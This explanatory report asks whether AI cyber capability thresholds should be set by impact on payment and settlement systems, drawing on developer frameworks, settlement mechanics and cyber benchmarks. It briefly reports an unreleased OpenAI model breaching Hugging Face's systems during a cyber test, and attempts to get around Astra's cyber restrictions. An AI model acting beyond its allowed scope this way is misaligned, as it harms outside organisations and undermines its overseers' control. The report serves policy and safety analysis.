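# Should AI cyber capability thresholds be set by the impact on financial infrastructure?

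## What a cyber capability threshold is, and how payment and settlement systems work

A cyber capability threshold is a level of skill at attacking computer systems. When an AI model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the model's release. Developers and lawmakers have so far tied these thresholds mainly to general hacking ability, but they could instead tie them to consequences in the systems that move money and securities between banks, such as a payment that misses its settlement deadline or an outage that outlasts the planned recovery time.

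The choice became a practical one in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and carry out multi-step attacks on its own. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether Mythos calls for a fundamental rethink of the resilience of financial market infrastructures (FMIs), the systems that clear, settle or record transactions. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole, went further in July. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) describes advances in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a source of systemic risk.

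### Capability, risk and uplift

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that people often confuse. A capability threshold is a predefined level of model ability at which the developer must take additional safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The paper's example of a risk threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage with its help. The example leaves both the percentage points and the amount of damage blank.

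Older industries have set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies had no clear limits like these and relied on capability thresholds instead.

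The same model capability can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose a model solves a hard capture-the-flag task, a test in which it must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. One criminal then uses the model to attack a company that has the same weakness and does not monitor its network. Another uses it to attack a bank whose staff fixed the weakness a month ago and would notice an intruder within minutes. The model has the same test score and the same position relative to a capability threshold in both cases, but it helps only the first criminal do more harm. Even then, it adds little if that criminal could already have bought a tool that does the same thing.

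Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other tools available, though usage of the term varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it most commonly means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The paper avoids it as a main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one form of uplift as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the expected probability without it.

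When uplift is measured as a ratio rather than a difference, the same figure can represent very different increases in successful attacks. If AI raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 6%, the uplift is three. The uplift is also three if the rate rises from 20% to 60%, but that adds 40 successful attacks per hundred attempts instead of four. Estimating harm from uplift therefore also requires the baseline success rate, the number of attempts and the damage that each success does.

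Measured uplift can also go out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 157 people, half of whom had access to AI tools, run between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest of three complete attack sequences, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder sequences with or without AI. Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

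That is a large change in capability. It is unclear how much it changes the risk, because the challenges included no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack and, as Sperisen and colleagues note, AI may be strengthening defenders too.

### How a large payment settles

Commercial banks hold deposit accounts at their central bank, and the balances on those accounts are their reserves. In the United States, reserves total about $3 trillion. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks settle by moving reserves between their accounts.

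In *The Payment System Puts a Floor on the Fed's Balance Sheet*, Duffie (2026) traces an $8 billion payment from Alpha, a firm that banks with Bank A, to Beta, a firm that banks with Bank B. Bank A reduces Alpha's deposit and instructs Fedwire, the large-value payment system of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), to move $8 billion from Bank A's reserve balance to Bank B's. Bank B receives a message with the details and credits Beta's account.

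| Balance, in $ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's reserves at the Federal Reserve | 100 | 92 |
| Bank B's reserves at the Federal Reserve | 50 | 58 |
| Alpha's deposit at Bank A | 20 | 12 |
| Beta's deposit at Bank B | 7 | 15 |

Neither bank is richer or poorer afterwards, because each bank's assets and liabilities have changed by the same amount. But Bank A's liquidity, the money it has on hand to make its next payments when they fall due, has changed.

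Fedwire processes each payment separately as soon as a bank requests it, a method called real-time gross settlement. The alternative is deferred net settlement, in which the operator collects payments into batches and each bank pays only the difference between what it owes and what others owe it. If Bank A owes Bank B $8 billion over a day and Bank B owes Bank A $7 billion, a net system moves $1 billion, while a gross system moves $15 billion. Netting therefore needs far less liquidity, but it delays settlement, and a bank could default before the batch settles.

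For the largest payments, central banks generally accept the need for more liquidity to avoid that risk. The British large-value system, CHAPS, also uses real-time gross settlement. It carries about 0.5% of UK payments by number but 92% of sterling payments by value, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. In 2024, CHAPS settled an average of £344 billion each working day. Fedwire moved about $4.5 trillion a day in late 2025.

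Settlement in these systems is also final. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a standard-setting body for payment systems, defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer at a legally defined moment. Because of finality, Bank B can use the $8 billion at once without worrying that Bank A might fail that afternoon. Finality also means that the system does not simply reverse a payment that was based on a false instruction, so somebody has to send the money back.

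A bank can only pay out what it has in its account. *How abundant are reserves?* (Afonso, Duffie and colleagues, 2022) explains that a bank that runs short can either borrow or wait for incoming payments to refill its balance. Borrowing from the Federal Reserve during the day used to be routine. In the first half of 2007, the ten largest US banks borrowed an average of $120 billion a day this way. Since 2020, the daily peak in such borrowing on Fedwire has averaged under $5 billion, partly because reserves are much larger and partly, according to Duffie, because big banks fear that borrowing would make them look unable to meet their liquidity needs.

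Banks appear to wait for one another's payments even when they hold large reserves. Afonso and colleagues studied the 15 most active banks on Fedwire during the first 100 business days of 2020, when total reserves stood well above $1 trillion. For every minute of the day, they compared what a bank sent with what it had received in the preceding 15 minutes, allowing for differences between banks, dates and times of day. A 1% increase in receipts predicted about 0.4% more in outgoing payments over the next minute, even after they accounted for each bank's balance at the start of the day. This correlation does not prove that any particular receipt released any particular payment, but it was stronger when reserves were lower, as one would expect if banks were using incoming money to make payments.

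Because of this dependence, an attack on one bank can harm others whose computers still work. If a bank can receive payments but cannot send them, money builds up in its account and its counterparties run short. They may slow their own payments to protect their balances, which leaves other banks short, and in the worst case the whole system gridlocks. Something similar happened after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when several large banks stopped operating. Until then, about $13 billion of reserves had supported more than $1.6 trillion of Fedwire payments a day, so each dollar changed hands around 125 times. Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* (2020) describes how funds got stuck at the closed banks and how the Federal Reserve supplied new reserves to cover the shortfall.

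In the financial literature, cyber contagion is the spread of harm from an attacked institution to others. It can happen through payments, shared technology or loss of confidence. How strongly payments spread harm depends on the payment system's rules, so outages of the same length can do different amounts of damage in different systems. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, have a liquidity savings mechanism, a queue in which large outgoing payments can offset incoming ones so that banks need smaller balances. Some operators also require banks to send a minimum share of the day's payments by a given hour.

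Trades in securities and derivatives also rely on other kinds of FMI. A central counterparty becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that the contract still holds if one side defaults. A central securities depository keeps the accounts in which securities are held and helps ensure that nobody creates, destroys or alters securities by accident or fraud. Most such systems use delivery versus payment, in which the security changes hands if and only if the money does.

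These arrangements remove the risk of handing over a bond and getting nothing for it, but they also link the systems to one another. CREST, the British securities settlement system, settled about £392 billion of such trades a day in 2024, with the payments made through accounts at the Bank of England. The central counterparty LCH is a direct participant in CHAPS. Central counterparties also share many members, as Money and Banking points out, so a problem at one large member can affect several counterparties at once.

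### What an attack can damage

Security specialists classify the damage from a cyberattack by which of three properties the victim loses. Availability means that people can use a system and its data when they need them. Integrity means that the data are correct and nobody has changed them without authority. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data.

A bank loses availability when it cannot send payments, and integrity when its ledger shows false balances. Losing integrity may be worse, because the bank cannot safely resume payments until it knows which records to trust, and some payments it made based on false records may already be final. Dark Reading's *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial System* (2020) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York predicted that an attack on the integrity of US financial systems could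 lead to an "unprecedented" reconciliation process. The theft of customer records is a breach of confidentiality, which may cost a bank a great deal even if every payment still settles on time.

### Three versions of the proposal

A threshold based on finance would take the rule from Koessler and colleagues and replace its sum of economic damage with an event in the payment system. One candidate is a failure to settle critical payments by the end of the day they are due, called the value date. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee already uses this deadline as its tolerance for disruption. A more severe candidate is a systemic event, a disruption that impairs the financial system's services to the wider economy rather than affecting only some firms.

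In its strongest form, the proposal replaces general benchmarks with financial impact. A developer would estimate how much its model raises the likelihood of the chosen event and add safeguards if the estimate exceeded a limit. Other industries usually compare estimates with limits in this way. A model with outstanding results on hacking tests could be released without further safeguards if its estimated effect on payments stayed low.

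Developers could also keep their general thresholds and add a financial tier. The new tier could have its own consequences, such as a duty to notify a regulator, while a model that crossed a general threshold would face the same restrictions as before.

The most modest version leaves release decisions to the general capability thresholds and uses financial impact only to check that those thresholds are set at the right level. Koessler and colleagues describe how to do this in three steps, which are deciding how much harm is acceptable, mapping how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and finding the level of ability at which the expected harm would exceed the limit. They recommend this indirect use for now, and only as one consideration among several, because risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They consider risk thresholds more principled but think developers can evaluate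 capability thresholds more reliably.

### Four premises

Behind all three versions lies the same argument, with four premises.

1. **Thresholds should track expected harm and not skill.** Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, observe that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards in place and the threats at the time. Many existing cyber thresholds, they find, rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios.
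2. **Test results can be translated into a likelihood of financial disruption.** Someone has to get from a score on a test to the chance of a successful attack on a defended institution, from there to an interruption of its payments, and from the interruption to its effect on other banks.
3. **Financial disruption is a good measure of severe harm.** A model that is dangerous to hospitals or power grids would have to show up as dangerous on the financial measure too, or some other rule would have to catch it.
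4. **Someone can set and check such a threshold in time.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. For a decision about release, they would also have to reach it before the model is out.

The replacement version needs all four premises to hold in full. A separate financial tier can rely on a weaker form of the third, because the general thresholds would still cover harm outside finance. A check on existing thresholds can rely on a weaker form of the second, because a rough estimate may be enough to show that a threshold is far too high or far too low. It also needs less from the fourth, because nobody would have to repeat the whole exercise for each new model.

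## How AI developers and laws define the threshold now

Seven large developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Six had set a cyber threshold by 2025, and none of the six mentions payment or settlement systems. Most of these thresholds describe a skill, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. Meta's describes scenarios, including one about fraud. Some companies and laws also define severe harm as a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage, but developers decide how skilled a model must be to cause it.

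Jackson and colleagues compared these frameworks in January 2026. The table below uses their comparison for every company except OpenAI, for which it takes the wording from OpenAI's own documents. The entries for the other companies date from 2025, and those companies may have changed their frameworks since. In these frameworks, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened target is a system whose owner has taken extra steps to make it hard to attack.

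| Company | Date of wording | Cyber threshold, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
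| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | 2025 | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft | 2025 | High: helps a low- to medium-skilled attacker cause major disruption. Critical: helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
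| Meta | 2025 | Makes one of three harmful outcomes possible: a break-in at a well-protected company, mass exploitation of zero-days, or large-scale fraud |
| xAI | 2025 | None for cyber. The company relied on a "basic refusal policy" |

### Thresholds based on skill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. OpenAI has elsewhere described High more plainly as the ability either to write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High.

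The Critical level requires much more independence. The model must find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and execute a new kind of attack given only a general goal. At this level, safeguards must cover development as well as release, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The Critical threshold looked remote when OpenAI defined it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold "extremely high". A model met the Critical threshold within seventeen months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed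 on 1 September that it did, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

OpenAI based its verdict on benchmarks and on tests in which experts had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how much damage attackers might do with the model, or to whom. OpenAI did consider risk at the next step, when it decided that its safeguards reduced the danger enough for release. It also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

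The definition may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The title refers to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

Other companies describe who is using the model as well as the model's capabilities. Amazon's threshold describes an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, and is met only if the model provides material uplift beyond publicly available research and tools. Microsoft considers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. Anthropic's 2025 policy focuses on the model's capabilities, though Jackson and colleagues note that the company's separate compliance framework also considers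 how novel, persistent and automated an attack is.

Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one in the table that mentions expected harm, which thresholds should track under the first premise of the finance proposal. But the quoted wording doesn't define "sufficient uplift" or "severe scale", so an evaluator would still have to decide how much help is sufficient and how large a harm is severe.

### Thresholds based on scenarios

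Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the model abilities that would make them possible. One outcome is the automated compromise of a company network that follows best security practice. In this scenario, the model handles the entire operation, through to a ransom demand or the theft of the company's most valuable secrets, and does so either quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. A model would be able to do this if it could solve complex capture-the-flag tasks as reliably as a professional.

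So Meta still uses a skill test in the end, but it also states in writing how the test relates to a particular harm. Others can examine that link and could object, for example, that solving planted puzzles does not show that a model can stay hidden in a monitored network for a week. That objection is harder to make against a threshold that only lists skills, because the company has not committed to an account of how those skills lead to harm.

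A finance-based threshold could take the same form. The outcome might be a failure to settle critical payments by the end of the value date, and the scenario would describe what an attacker had to achieve first. The enabling abilities would probably overlap heavily with those Meta already tests for, since an attacker would still have to break into a well-protected network, but the steps after the break-in would be the difficult part.

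Meta's fraud outcome is the closest to finance of the company thresholds in the comparison. It covers widespread economic damage to people or companies from long-running scams, such as those in which a criminal builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. The model would have to automate the whole scam, including moving the funds. But these scams use payment systems that are working normally. The victim sends the money, the banks settle the payment, and the victim bears the loss. Whether a model crosses this threshold therefore doesn't show whether it could disrupt payments between banks.

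Several other companies refer to critical systems or critical infrastructure. Microsoft's High level includes attacks on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to hardened critical systems. The US government counts financial services among its critical infrastructure sectors, so an evaluator could reasonably apply such wording to a payment system, though the wording doesn't require it. OpenAI's examples of the harm it fears from a Critical model involve military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

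### Thresholds based on amounts of harm

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get the most attention. In 2025, xAI used much lower figures, defining a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

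Lawmakers have chosen figures closer to xAI's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed it that December with an agreement to amend it to resemble California's law.

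The EU Code describes cyber offence qualitatively. As OpenAI words it, the category covers the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by making them much easier to start or much more damaging. A major attack on a payment system would surely qualify, but so would one on a hospital network or a power grid.

None of these amounts is a full risk threshold, because none has a stated likelihood. A rule that refers to a "material" risk of $1 billion in losses specifies the severity but leaves the likelihood to judgement. Two companies could accept the $1 billion figure, but one might act when the chance of such losses reached 1 in 10,000 while the other waited until it reached 1 in 100.

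The harm figures also seem to have little influence on where developers set capability thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework uses a harm level of hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which is at least 200 times the governance framework's $1 billion and at least 40 times its 50 deaths. Yet the governance framework's top cyber tier has the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, and its middle tier closely follows the High level.

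If OpenAI had calculated the skill levels from the amounts of harm, the lower amount would probably have produced a lower skill level. It is more likely that the amounts help OpenAI decide which dangers to track, and that its experts then judge which skills would make those dangers real. That approach is defensible, but it means that adding a financial harm to the definition might not change the skill thresholds. The addition would make a difference only if someone worked out what level of skill produces that harm and moved the threshold if it was set at a different level.

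According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute sets the amount of harm but leaves developers to choose the test for it. A dollar figure suits some financial harms better than others. Stolen money is clearly a loss, but a payment that settles a day late may cost its recipient a lot or almost nothing.

### What the Berkeley review criticises

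Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, make five criticisms of industry thresholds. A finance-based threshold would help with some of the problems they describe and could make one worse.

Their most familiar complaint is that companies write of "meaningful" or "material" uplift and "reasonably" hardened targets without defining the terms. Two evaluators could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether its target was reasonably hardened. A missed settlement deadline is much more definite, because the operator's records show whether it happened. But a threshold set before a model's release would concern the likelihood of a missed deadline, which would be only as definite as the method used to estimate it.

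The review also objects to all-or-nothing cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds expressed as probabilities, derived with Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities). Some companies have at least used numbers. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set its threshold in 2024 at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. In a 2023 draft, OpenAI suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. It then dropped the number, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. All of these numbers measure the attacker's effort. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack could mean ten times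 as many attacks, or hardly any more if money wasn't holding attackers back.

Another weakness is that many companies judge a new model against existing ones, including models that anyone can download. If every release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass while the total danger keeps growing. OpenAI partly guards against this. It tracks a type of risk only if the harm was not already possible with existing tools, and it gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of that baseline. However, its High cyber threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year. A financial threshold would have the same problem, since any increase in the likelihood of a payment failure has to be measured against a baseline.

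Companies also do not always specify what they are assessing. The same model may be far more dangerous when used by an expert rather than a novice, or with specialist tools. Jackson and colleagues worry that companies underestimate the risk when they test a model without expert attackers. OpenAI partly allows for this in its governance framework by treating a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. Measuring harm in missed payments would still leave the attacker's skill and tools unspecified.

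The remaining criticism is that thresholds focus on new and spectacular attacks. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a fully automated break-in at a company with state-of-the-art security, which they consider a low-probability, high-impact event. Common attacks may become cheaper and more frequent without crossing any threshold. A threshold based on the failure of a large-value payment system could have this fault in an extreme form, because such failures are rare. A model that made ordinary fraud and extortion much cheaper might barely change the likelihood of such a failure.

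Their remedy is to break thresholds into parts that developers can monitor together and connect to several scenarios. Financial disruption would fit well as one of those scenarios but less well as the only one, which counts against the version of the proposal that replaces general thresholds altogether.

### Expected harm or measurable skill

Nearly everyone in this debate cares about a model's skill because of the harm it could cause, but they disagree about how explicitly a developer should connect the two. OpenAI describes its thresholds as points at which a model could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, while Meta starts from the harm.

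Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, which lets outsiders criticise the reasoning behind a threshold. If a developer only says that its threshold is finding zero-days without help, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether that is too high or too low. Once the developer has stated an acceptable level of harm and how the capability could cause it, outsiders can challenge specific assumptions, such as the number of attackers or the time defenders need to fix a flaw.

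When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's restrictions on cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals reduce the harm that attackers can do with Astra but not its underlying skill, so it remains above the Critical threshold however often it refuses. The percentages do not show how much harm refusals prevent, because OpenAI chose the requests and a determined attacker can keep trying. Even so, OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on safeguards like these, and so on a judgement about risk that no capability threshold includes.

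The developers' best reply is that they can measure capability before release. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it can find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It also needs tests it can repeat quickly, because it now releases models more often. Developers can test hacking skill with a computer and a target, but to estimate harm they need information about criminals who have not yet tried the model and defenders who have not yet responded to it.

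OpenAI's account of its tests somewhat weakens this reply. Its governance framework describes the routine pre-release tests as proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. To decide, OpenAI also consults experts and outside evaluators and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Astra was considered a possible Critical model for more than three weeks before it was confirmed as one.

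Capability is therefore easier to measure than harm. Both require judgement, but estimating harm requires everything that judging capability does and much more. That is a strong reason to keep capability as the trigger for action on each new model. It is a much weaker reason never to check whether the trigger is set at the right level, because a developer could do that work once and revisit it when circumstances change.

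The commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework also questions whether cyber misuse needs such strict thresholds. A company that provides a model only through its own servers can withdraw it after discovering misuse, and people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. This reasoning is sound for fraud, where losses build up case by case, but less reassuring for an attack on a payment system, which might do most of its damage on the first day. It also does not apply to downloadable models, which the developer cannot withdraw.

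Harm can also occur before release. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another organisation's systems. No criminal customer was involved. OpenAI now plans for unauthorised actions by the model as well as for malicious users, including in its internal work. A finance-based threshold that counted only the harm customers might do after release would not cover such incidents.

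### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to development based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. These limits would not be tied to hacking or any other particular harm.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

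loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before later training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked the loss since at least 2019 and has tested models on private code from GPT-3.5 onwards. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics by the time it had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity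 of about 2.1).

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. This is the strongest argument for a general measure such as perplexity, and it applies to finance too. A limit on perplexity could stop a model whose most dangerous ability nobody had foreseen, while a threshold tied to payment failures can only catch dangers that somebody has thought to connect to payments. Pachocki proposes that developers stay below the limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

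OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal as a series of agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem if every company used the same text.

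AI developers and laws do not currently define the threshold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and noted that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. A shared test text would help, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model predicts a text unusually well if it has already seen it.

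Kaplan's more fundamental objection is that pretraining accounts for only part of what a model can do. Developers also use reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Perplexity doesn't reflect this difference because it arose after pretraining. Kaplan argues that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the objection is strongest against a limit that uses perplexity alone.

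A perplexity limit is especially awkward for cyber risk because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to attack a bank, yet the limit would treat them alike. Hacking skill is more closely related to harm than perplexity but harder to measure, and financial impact is closer still to harm and much harder to measure. With a limit on either perplexity or financial impact, a developer would still need to test what the finished model can do.

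According to the Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for outside checks of the result, even though each company would calculate its score from code that no competitor can see. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of outside checks by evaluators who work inside the companies.

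## What cyber tests of AI models measure

Tests of a model's hacking ability differ mainly in how much of the attack the tester has already done. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester plants a weakness and the model only has to exploit it. In an exploit benchmark, the model receives a real software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. In a cyber range, the model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated network, so it has to plan the route and recover from its own mistakes. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model's help. Most scores record whether the attacker got in. A few tests put a dollar value on the result, but they count stolen money or rewards for reporting flaws, which are poor guides to the harm from interrupted payments.

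### Capture-the-flag tasks

Each capture-the-flag task tests a single skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The score is the share of attempts in which the model finds a hidden string of text, the flag.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete the expert tier before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. A gap of a few points probably means little, since the same model's score can shift by as much between reports.

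Older tests of this kind have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a fixed score, but it can no longer show which strong models are stronger than others. If a developer had set its threshold at 90% on Cybench, for example, most new frontier models would now cross it, and the threshold would not help identify which ones needed extra safeguards.

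Meta's 2025 framework treats skill at complex capture-the-flag tasks as evidence that a model could compromise a well-protected company. AISI is more cautious because even its expert tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may link dozens of steps across many machines over days or weeks.

### Measuring skill in hours of human work

AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

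2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for the horizon of 4.7 months since late 2024, which the institute estimated in February 2026. In November 2025, it had estimated 8 months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one.

Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

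The AISI estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It depends more on the tasks than on any one model. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. For well over half of the suite, AISI relied on experts' guesses about duration because nobody had timed a person doing the task.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI calls relatively low. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes the period before Mythos, and this suite cannot show how fast models have improved since.

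### Exploit benchmarks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must get the target to run code with privileges an outsider should not have. A hidden token shows whether it succeeded, and an AI judge checks that it used the flaw it was given.

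Because the model starts from a known flaw, the test provides little evidence of its ability to find flaws. In the main experiment, models had two hours and one attempt per flaw, and the testers switched off the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in the set, or 17%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought only 60 to 70% of the flaws were exploitable. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable ones.

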